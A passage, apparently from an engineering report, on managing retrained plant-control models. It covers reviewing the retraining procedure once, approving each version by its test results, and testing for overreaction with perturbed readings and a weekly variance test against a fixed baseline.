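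Most plants would do better to treat the retraining procedure as the modification and review it fully once. That review would approve the data sources, limits, tests and fallback plan. An engineer could then approve each new version based on its test results. The plant would need to repeat the full review if a version failed or if somebody changed the reward, inputs or limits. If a faulty version could cause a dangerous event, every version should have a full review.

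For this to work, the tests have to measure overreaction. Before installing a version, engineers can give it recorded readings with one raised by a standard deviation, and compare how far it and the approved version move the setpoint. After installation, a week of readings taken every five minutes gives 2,016 values. If the readings are independent and the baseline is well established, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect an 11% rise in variance about 85% of the time and would almost never miss a rise of a third. Run weekly, it would give a false alarm about once every two years. As with the variance limit, the baseline should stay fixed from version to version, so that small weekly increases cannot add up unnoticed.
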